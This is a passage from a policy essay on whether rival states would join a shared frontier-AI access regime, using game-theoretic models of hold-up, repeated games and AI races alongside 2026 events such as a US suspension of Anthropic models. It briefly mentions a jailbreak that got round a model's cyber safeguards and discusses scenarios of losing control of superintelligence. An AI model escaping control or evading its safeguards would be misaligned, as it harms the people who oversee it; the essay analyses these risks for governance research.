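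Bucknall and colleagues show that joint safety research, though it may seem an easier place to begin, carries some of the same risks as sharing the technology itself. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. A rival that learned to do it well would therefore gain capability as well as safety. Writing good tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and a government may not want to share that knowledge with a rival.

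Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical safety research and judge two of them, verification mechanisms and shared protocols, most likely to suit cooperation between rivals. A method for checking how much computing a data centre is doing is useful only if both sides trust it, so each has an interest in letting the other examine it. Knowing how to check a training run also doesn't teach anyone how to carry out a better one. A protocol for reporting accidents can specify whom to call and what to tell them without describing the model's design. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War when they worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which made later arms control agreements easier to reach.

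Using a verification method reveals more about a country than designing one does. Inspectors who count chips also learn where the country keeps them, which would be useful to an enemy. Research on verification could support an agreement on limits, but it gives participants very little access to AI, so a state would not join to obtain the technology.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

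The agreements the two governments reached in 2026 were mostly of this less revealing sort. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. According to AP's *Trump hails deep friendship with Xi as China’s leader urges ‘healthy’ competition*, when Xi Jinping arrived in Washington in September, he wanted looser restrictions on advanced chips, and American officials had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

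The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two measures for the Chinese side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. In trade, too, the two governments seemed to be watching each other's gains. The Korea Times describes better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and only for goods that neither side considered sensitive.

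On chips, by contrast, the United States tightened its restrictions on China. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. In a release dated 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to prevent this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster. The rule also formally repeals the three-tier system of 2025, which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

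The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

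The meeting produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent described it on television the next day, and a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that this had nothing to do with competition. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's published account was more general. According to the Xinhua text in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times reported that the scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

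That week fits the view that rivals agree to mutual restraint more readily than they share technology. Relative gains may explain this, since a shared rule can benefit both sides equally without either handing anything over. If a rule on human control is worth 2 to each side, and each subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own, each values the rule at 2 − 2k, which is positive for every k below 1.

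It is still weak evidence, because the restraint required little of either country. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends this to other major operations, but it has no public text and no inspections. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human who approved each recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the wording of the agreement. A limit on the size of training runs would constrain both countries far more, and probably not equally, since it could preserve the leader's advantage or give the follower time to catch up. Nothing they agreed to in 2026 shows that they would accept such a limit.

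Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. He has an interest in presenting American policy as successful. If he is right, China is turning down some of its existing access to avoid depending on an American supplier, and it might also turn down a regime that offered more access of this kind. Chinese companies may instead have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad. The new rule should help to show which explanation is right. If H200 orders rise as the rented chips become unavailable, China was using those chips as a substitute, but if orders stay low, the wish for independence is the more likely reason.

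### Rivals that did share

Rivals have sometimes gone beyond mutual restraint and shared technology. The best-known case is the International Space Station, to which Russia brought long experience of keeping crews in orbit and the United States brought money and the space shuttle. For nine years after the shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the station. The partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

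The International Space Station offers some support for the argument that access can persuade even a capable state to accept rules. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993 as part of a wider bargain in which Russia agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports and to withhold rocket-engine technology it had promised to India. But Russia also received hundreds of millions of dollars when its space industry was desperate for money, so it is hard to tell how much its agreement was due to access and how much to the money.

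Conditions were also unusually good. The Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier, and Washington worried more about Russia's weakness than its strength, so k, in Grieco's terms, was low. The station's design protected secrets, because each side could build its own modules at home and needed to agree mainly on how they would connect. American engineers could use a Russian module without learning how to make one. A jointly trained AI model has no parts that countries could build separately in this way. The closest equivalent might be for each country to keep its own model and let the other send it queries, but this is ordinary interface access, and each country would still depend on the other for access.

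Bucknall and colleagues also mention ITER, the international fusion project, in which rival powers share costs and technical difficulties that would be hard for any of them to bear alone. It is nine years behind schedule, and they note that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it. Members can tolerate such a delay when none of them could have finished sooner alone. In AI, the leader is only months ahead, so a similar delay would give it a strong reason to stay out of a shared regime.

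Companies and universities have shared much more than governments have. American and Chinese researchers write papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that developers everywhere adopted because it made much deeper neural networks practical. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Both countries gained, and it is hard to say which gained more. But most of this happened before their governments regarded AI as a strategic technology. Bucknall and colleagues point out that AI first became a topic at a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, when the United States was already restricting the sale of advanced chips.

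## Whether a promise of access can be believed

A state that joins a shared access regime usually has to give something up before it gets much back. It might stop training its own frontier models this year in return for access over the next twenty years, which would depend on whoever runs the shared systems. The argument from access assumes that the state believes this access will continue.

Economists call the danger a hold-up problem. One party makes a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the other keeps to the deal, and the other then demands better terms because the first can't back out. For example, once a company has dug a coal mine beside the region's only power station, the station's owner may demand a lower price for the coal.

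A provider of AI could cut a member off, demand more money or political favours, or let the service get worse. Members would find worse service the hardest to notice. The provider could slow down answers, limit how many copies run at once, or keep its newest model for domestic use while members get an older one still called "frontier".

### Capable states have more to lose

Suppose that membership is worth 10 to any state if the provider keeps its promise. If the provider breaks it, the state is left with 1, because by then it has closed its laboratories or built its public services around a system it can no longer use. Call the value of staying out S, and the chance that the provider keeps its word q. The state should join if

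10q + 1 × (1 − q) ≥ S, which means q ≥ (S − 1)/9.

| State | Value of staying out (S) | Lowest q at which it joins |
|---|---|---|
| State without capacity | 2 | 11% |
| Capable follower | 6 | 56% |
| State close to the frontier | 9 | 89% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A state close to the frontier needs to be almost certain that the provider will keep its promise, while a state without capacity can risk relying on a rather unreliable provider, even though both would gain the same 10 from a kept promise.

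A government that gives up its own programme may struggle to restart it if the provider cheats. A laboratory that stops training models soon loses its researchers, many of them to companies in the frontier state, and their unwritten knowledge goes with them. Qian's figures on Chinese researchers in America suggest that most of those who move will stay. The laboratory's chips also age. Open-weight models would let the state keep using AI that is only some months behind the frontier, but they wouldn't replace the team it needs to build the next model.

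*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, proposes such a bargain. Nine founding countries led by the United States would build artificial general intelligence together in an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. Countries outside the project could stay "in good standing" by agreeing not to train frontier models. In return they would get cheap but restricted access through an interface, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the project's equity, and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Interface access is the easiest kind to withdraw, and a country would be accepting it in place of the ability to build its own frontier models.

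### The suspension of June 2026

The US government cut foreign users off from frontier models in 2026, though it had never promised them access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June order to suspend all access to the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans.

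The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that Amazon had reportedly raised cybersecurity concerns too. The research firm Gartner described the government's action as the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

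The controls lasted 18 days. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company would install new filters against harmful cyber requests and give the government access to models before their release. The American government thus gained early access to future models as part of the settlement, while foreign customers regained the access they had before.

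Washington asked the foreign users for nothing, so this wasn't a hold-up in the economists' sense. But a country that had closed its own laboratories would still have gone without the models for those 18 days, and on 12 June it could not have known how long that would last.

The suspension also exposes a difficulty for any regime that exists partly for safety, which can't promise uninterrupted access because it must be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". A regime could promise its members a process of that kind and let them see the evidence and have a say in the decision, neither of which foreign governments could do on 12 June.

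### "Trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. They discussed letting select "trusted partners" use advanced American models, mainly in conversation with Lutnick around the opening dinner, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The partners might be countries or companies. According to CEPA, Lutnick pitched the idea. None of these reports lists the partners or models, or says how long the access would last or what a partner would owe in return.

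French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it might be shut off at any moment, and he expected progress on broadening access within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders' joint statement promised much less. It asked officials and experts to study the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs, while the access scheme was still under discussion, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

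Once Washington lifted the controls, foreigners could use Fable again as ordinary customers, and the scheme became less urgent. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the Commerce Department had kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit. By then the European Commission was negotiating directly with Anthropic for access to Mythos through the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Even if those talks succeeded, an American official could still revoke the access.

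Britain had a stronger claim to be a trusted partner than almost any other country, since its AI Security Institute routinely tested American models before release. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays the story and adds that Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. That is reasonable, but a partner that has to wait for that work loses part of the head start that makes early access valuable.

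The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph, as relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American decisions had narrowed Britain's access and then widened it again within weeks.

The G7 does not appear to have adopted an access scheme by December 2026. Its digital ministers agreed in October to cooperate more closely on safety, to discuss faster reporting of cyberattacks, and to consider common methods of assessing risk, but *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* does not mention access to models. The US administration did run a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies early access to new models, but its terms seem to have been unclear, judging by the headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

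In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes joint work against theft and smuggling, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions working groups, including one on AI adoption. Neither reports a guarantee that the partners, who promised to help protect the technology, can use American models.

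### How capable followers reacted

European officials took the June order as a reason to build more at home. A Commission spokesman said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on access "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". The suspension strengthened an existing policy. CEPA, which quotes both, notes that the Commission had announced its plan to depend less on American technology shortly before the order.

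Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed. A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were simultaneously joining the American supply-chain initiative, working with American companies where they could, and building alternatives to what they couldn't get.

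In the same month as the suspension, 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI opportunity, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Signing required little of them, so it doesn't show that they trusted Washington's promises. In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands and three other countries signed a safety pledge with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the companies agreed to some independent testing and to early warnings, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. A pledge from a company gives these countries more information about the models, but it can't protect them from an American export order.

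China made a competing offer while the G7 was still meeting. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation. A country that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model doesn't have to rely on a promise of access to that model, because nobody can take the copy back, but it still has to trust China to publish the next one.

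### When a provider keeps its word

Suppose a provider expects to deal with the same partners year after year. It might gain something by breaking its promise today, but the partners would then stop cooperating, and it would lose the benefits of their cooperation. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

Let future cooperation be worth 1 to the provider in each period, and let the gain from breaking the promise be 5, once. The discount factor, δ, is what a benefit in the next period is worth today as a fraction of the same benefit now. The provider's future cooperation is then worth

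δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

It keeps its word if this sum is at least 5, and so if δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

The discount factor falls with impatience and with the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason, such as an election. Suppose a period is a year and the provider discounts next year's benefits by 5% even when it is sure of getting them. The relationship must then have at least an 88% chance of surviving each year, because 0.95 × 0.88 is about 0.83. That compounds to roughly a 59% chance of surviving a four-year presidential term. Ministers who remember how American chip policy changed between 2024 and 2026 might well put the chance lower.

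More generally, if cooperation is worth c per period and breaking the promise gains G, δ must be at least G/(G + c). A partner that supplies something essential has a larger c and can rely more on the provider's self-interest. At c = 2 the threshold falls to 5/7, or 0.71, and at c = 0.2 it rises to 0.96. The Netherlands, which can slow the delivery of chip-making machines, is therefore in a stronger position than a country that only buys. (A weak partner may still be safe if the provider has little to gain by cheating it.)

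The calculation assumes that the partners would stop cooperating if the provider broke its promise. A country that has given up its own laboratories may have no alternative to the provider, and would then keep cooperating on worse terms. The provider would lose less by breaking its promise, so requiring members to give up their laboratories also weakens their ability to punish it.

The events of 2026 fit this model only loosely. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden cut-off showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the government's programme for exporting American AI. If so, they gave little weight to what foreign customers might do later. Washington lifted the controls within three weeks, but in his letter, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's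 new commitments, so fear of losing those customers may have had little to do with it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider, which, if correct, means that c was small.

### A provider that no longer needs anyone

All of this depends on the provider wanting something from its partners later. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, as defined earlier, might not. It might have weapons against which the others had no defence, and an economy that no longer needed their chips, markets or engineers. Future cooperation would then be worth 0 in every period, and

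δ × 0 + δ² × 0 + … = 0,

which is less than 5 whatever the value of δ. A very patient government would break its promise as readily as a hasty one.

The provider's promise can lose credibility before it gains the advantage. Suppose it sees a 15% chance each year of gaining it, and that the advantage would be worth the same whether or not it had kept its word until then. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is below the 5/6 needed to sustain the bargain. Its partners can calculate this too, so they have reason to refuse the bargain years before anyone has such a lead. A joint project to build superintelligence therefore requires partners to trust the provider most in the future where it would have the least reason to keep its promise.

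A promise of access might still be believed for two reasons, though neither fully removes the doubt. First, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and a leader only a few months ahead can hardly count on one. Second, as the leader comes to need cooperation less, it may also gain less by breaking its promise. A country that had become enormously rich would save almost nothing by cancelling a small income for poorer states, and ordinary decency or domestic opinion might be enough to keep it paying. A promise to share medicines or money could survive for this reason, but a promise to share control would be much less likely to, because keeping it would mean giving up the advantage itself.

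### Making the promise harder to break

*Phased steps.* The two sides can exchange small concessions so that neither risks much at a time. China, for instance, might halt a training programme without dismantling it, and restart if American access failed to arrive. If the provider shares access in ten equal stages, it gains only 0.5 by breaking its promise after the first, and a discount factor of 1/3 is enough for it to keep its promise. After the tenth stage, it could gain the full 5, and the required discount factor is again 5/6. Phasing protects the early exchanges and gives both sides time to learn about each other, but the finished arrangement must be credible without it. A halted laboratory also loses staff, so a halt that was reversible in the first year may not be in the third.

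The provider can put something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it breaks the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.7, future cooperation is worth about 2.3, so a deposit of 2.7 would supply the rest of what is needed to deter a breach. The deposit still deters when the provider no longer needs its partners, as long as the provider still values the deposit and can't seize it. The parties also need a neutral judge to decide whether a suspension like the one in June was a breach or a justified precaution. No government could deposit anything worth as much as lasting dominance over its rivals.

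*Treaty law.* A ratified treaty binds later governments more firmly than a leader's assurance. In 1946, for example, Congress ended the nuclear cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Churchill. A treaty can also set out when a provider may suspend access and how much notice it must give. But treaties usually allow withdrawal and exceptions for national security, and no court can force a nuclear power to run a data centre for foreigners. Forethought's draft treaty is also weaker for smaller members because it would be replaced by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI, whichever is sooner. Forethought sensibly wants to avoid fixing major decisions too early, but members might have to renegotiate just when the leader's bargaining power had become overwhelming.

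Outside inspectors could send the same test questions through a member's interface and the provider's own, and compare the scores. This would catch a provider that was secretly serving its partners a worse model, which the partners might otherwise not notice and so couldn't punish. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a better model that the provider had never declared. They also couldn't restore access after an open cut-off, which everyone would see without an inspection.

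*Split weights.* Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights, if this is technically feasible, and giving each of the nine founders a part, so that unlocking the model would take at least two-thirds of them, or six. In a standard method for sharing a key this way, cryptographers hide the key as the starting value of a curve that six points determine, and give each member one point. Any six members can redraw the curve and read off the key, but five learn nothing, because infinitely many such curves pass through their five points.

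The United States would then need five partners to unlock the model, and any four founders could block this by refusing. Split weights therefore protect an existing model while it is locked. But it has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the chips it runs on may then be able to copy it. The method also doesn't protect the next model. In Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. If their government left the project, their engineers would still know how to build the system and could train another.

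The arrangement also creates a hold-up problem for the United States. Once it has put its best work into the shared model, four smaller countries could refuse to unlock the model without a new concession. That power might reassure the smaller countries, but it gives the United States another reason not to join.

*Data centres in several countries.* Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with shutdown switches that the leaders of all the founders could use. This is meant to stop the United States from creating AGI and then taking over the data centres. If it tried, its partners could switch off the half on their own soil. By the growth rates used earlier, losing that half would set the American effort back about six months. The delay would be a real penalty, but a government that expects to dominate the world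 afterwards might accept it.

The switches for the American half are less dependable, since soldiers or engineers on site could disconnect them. A switch can also only destroy value, so Germany could use it to deny the United States a model but not to make the United States supply Germany with one. And if any government could use the switches alone, a quarrel or a stolen password might shut down everyone's hospitals and banks.

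A capable state can protect itself more simply by keeping its own laboratory. Suppose the follower in the first example does this, and the upkeep lowers the value of a kept promise from 10 to 9, while having the laboratory raises the value of a broken one from 1 to 4. The follower then needs only a 40% chance that the provider will keep its word, down from 56%. But a regime meant to limit frontier training would have to allow the laboratory and inspect it to make sure its staff were not secretly building the next model.

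## Shared danger as a reason to join

A frontier state that has no use for a regime's AI may still want to join, because joining could slow a race it expects to end badly. If the United States and China both hurry to build systems that nobody can control, the result could ruin both, whoever finishes first. The leader would then join to get the follower to slow down, even if the shared models were worse than its own.

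### When joining beats racing

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models this choice for two rival powers. These guarantees are devices attached to AI chips that could prove or enforce how owners use the chips. The paper mainly examines whether the two powers would keep an existing agreement, but it treats the decision to join as another round of the same game.

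Let the agreement be worth 1 to each power. Aarne and Petrie mean by this that each keeps roughly its present position and that together they avoid the worst risks. Without an agreement they race, and with probability d the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both, such as a loss of control over AI or a great-power war. If they escape that, a power wins with probability w and gets W, or loses and gets L. It should join if

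1 ≥ (1 − d)(wW + (1 − w)L).

Aarne and Petrie set L at 0, which makes defeat by a rival as bad as the catastrophe. If we keep that assumption for now and set d at 0.3, a leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 0.7 × 0.8 × W, or 0.56W, so it joins unless winning is worth more than about 1.79 times the agreement. A follower with a 20% chance values the race at 0.14W, so it joins unless winning is worth more than about 7.1 times the agreement. The leader is again harder to persuade, because joining spares both states the same risk of catastrophe but requires the leader to give up a larger chance of winning.

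It is hard to say whether W is above or below 1.79. Aarne and Petrie estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in simple proportion, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. They settle on a W of at most 1.5 and a chance of catastrophe, d, of at least 0.1, and conclude that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join on plausible values. At 1.5 and 0.1, that leader would narrowly refuse, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.08, which is above 1. It would join only if d were at least about 17%. They also write that no state would race once d exceeds 1/W, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/W. If W is 4, d has to reach 75%, not 25%, before even a state certain of winning would hold back.

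Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that setting L at 0 makes joining look more attractive than it is, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone die. If L is 0.3, the leader's limit falls from 1.79 to 1.71 and the follower's from 7.1 to 5.9. The follower's limit falls further because the follower is more likely to lose.

A concession from the follower can persuade the leader to join. If W is 2.2, the race is worth 1.23 to the leader and 0.31 to the follower, so the leader refuses an agreement worth 1 to each. If the follower gives up something worth 0.25 to each of them, perhaps by accepting a lower ceiling on its computing power, the leader gets 1.25 and the follower 0.75, and both prefer the agreement. With L at 0, the race has a combined value of 0.7W, against 2 for the agreement, so some concession can make both prefer the agreement as long as W is below about 2.86.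 Above that, any concession large enough to persuade the leader would leave the follower worse off than racing.

### Two kinds of dilemma

The comparison so far is between a world where both powers hold back and one where both race. But each power controls only its own choice, so what it should do also depends on what it could gain by racing while its rival holds back.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small game in which two players each decide whether to let AI systems design better AI systems. A player gains 1 only if it does so itself, but each player that does so creates a risk r that both bear. If the risks add up, the total is 2r when both players do so. If they don't, the total is r whether one player does so or both do. The table gives one player's payoffs, with the player here being a state.

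| Outcome | Risks add up, r = 0.75 | Risks don't add up, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival races | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the risks add up, racing raises a state's payoff by 0.25, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get −0.5 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the other column, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because racing would lower its payoff by 0.5. It should race only if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

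In a trust dilemma, each state only needs assurance that its rival will hold back. In the right-hand column, a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, so a regime that let each side see the other's data centres might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, even proof that the rival is holding back doesn't give a state reason to do the same, because the payoff from racing is still 0.25 higher. The regime also has to make racing less attractive, for instance by ensuring that the other side finds out and responds.

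Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumed a prisoner's dilemma and calculated how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In an illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, but 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes racing and the cheating country gets only 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Each country will pay for that much monitoring only if it costs less than the 1.5 the country gains from the agreement, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe.

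### Which dilemma is the AI race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma. It starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, the paper argues, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres. A system able to defeat great powers would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and progress would probably have been too fast for anyone to learn how to control it. Even under control, it would give the few people who commanded it enough power to end democracy at home.

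In one example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Each state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so inspections could be quite unreliable and still give it enough assurance.

The danger still doesn't produce restraint by itself. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The government considers a Chinese victory no better than a loss of control, so it builds the system. An agreement could reverse that decision, without making the government care more about humanity, by bringing the chance of a Chinese system below 10%.

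The argument is weakest in its assumption about what states want. A government that also valued dominance for its own sake might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The entry condition shows how easily this could happen. Suppose W is 1.6 and d is 0.3. The leader joins, because an open race is worth only 0.90 to it. But if it could cheat secretly and raise its chance of winning from 80% to 95%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.06, more than joining is worth. Assurance would be enough to get this state to join, but it would comply only if cheating would be detected quickly.

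*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a greater shared danger doesn't deter the race at all. Suppose winning is worth 5, and the first deployment brings an expected loss of 10 to everyone, whoever makes it. A state that deploys first gets 5 − 10 = −5, while a state that lets its rival deploy first gets −10. The loss is the same either way, so the state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. The paper adds that a higher risk widens the range of cases in which rivals race to this kind of outcome.

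I think each argument is right about a different situation. The shared danger doesn't affect the decision of a state that can only choose who deploys first, because the danger is the same either way. It matters once the state can choose whether anyone deploys at all, and that choice is the main thing a regime could give a frontier state.

### What rivals know about each other

In the condition for joining, d is fixed, but in practice it depends on how many precautions the racers skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds.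 Here e is the enmity between the teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

For two teams whose abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

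Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk in every row. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's ability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams that don't know any team's ability, the risk rises from the 50% in the first row to 80%.

That kind of ignorance is no longer possible, because anyone can read Epoch AI's index and see roughly how far apart American and Chinese models are. The index does not cover models that the laboratories have yet to release.

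Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model luck also matters, though it matters less the more "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.2 might give a 55% chance of winning in a race with little decisiveness and a 98% chance in a very decisive one. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that when both sides' abilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive.

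This mostly favours a regime with inspectors, who would inevitably reveal to each side how far the other had got. The exception is a concern for AI, because systems that speed up AI research could make a small lead decisive, and the two frontier states are only months apart. If an agreement between them collapsed, each would know how close the other was. But not knowing a rival's progress is also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

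### Could a pause serve each state's own interest?

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for safety. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows the harm from losing control, C, to exceed the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.

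In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states, where small leads matter a good deal, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the losing state forfeits only 70% of the prize, the first limit falls to about 0.8, so reducing the loss from defeat makes a pause easier to reach.

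In their results for unequal states, the follower is harder to persuade than the leader, which seems to contradict Aarne and Petrie's results. A state with an 80% chance of winning would join a mutual pause even if C were as low as 0.04, while the follower would not join until C reached about 3.1.

The two models differ in how the agreement affects the leader's advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the pause leaves the leader's chance of winning at 80%, so the leader gives up nothing by pausing with its rival, while the follower can no longer hope to overtake it by taking risks. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement is worth the same to both powers, so the leader loses its advantage. A regime that pools frontier AI is much closer to Aarne and Petrie's agreement. If the argument for joining is shared danger, the United States should be easier to persuade to accept a plain agreement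 to slow down, which preserves its lead, than a shared laboratory.

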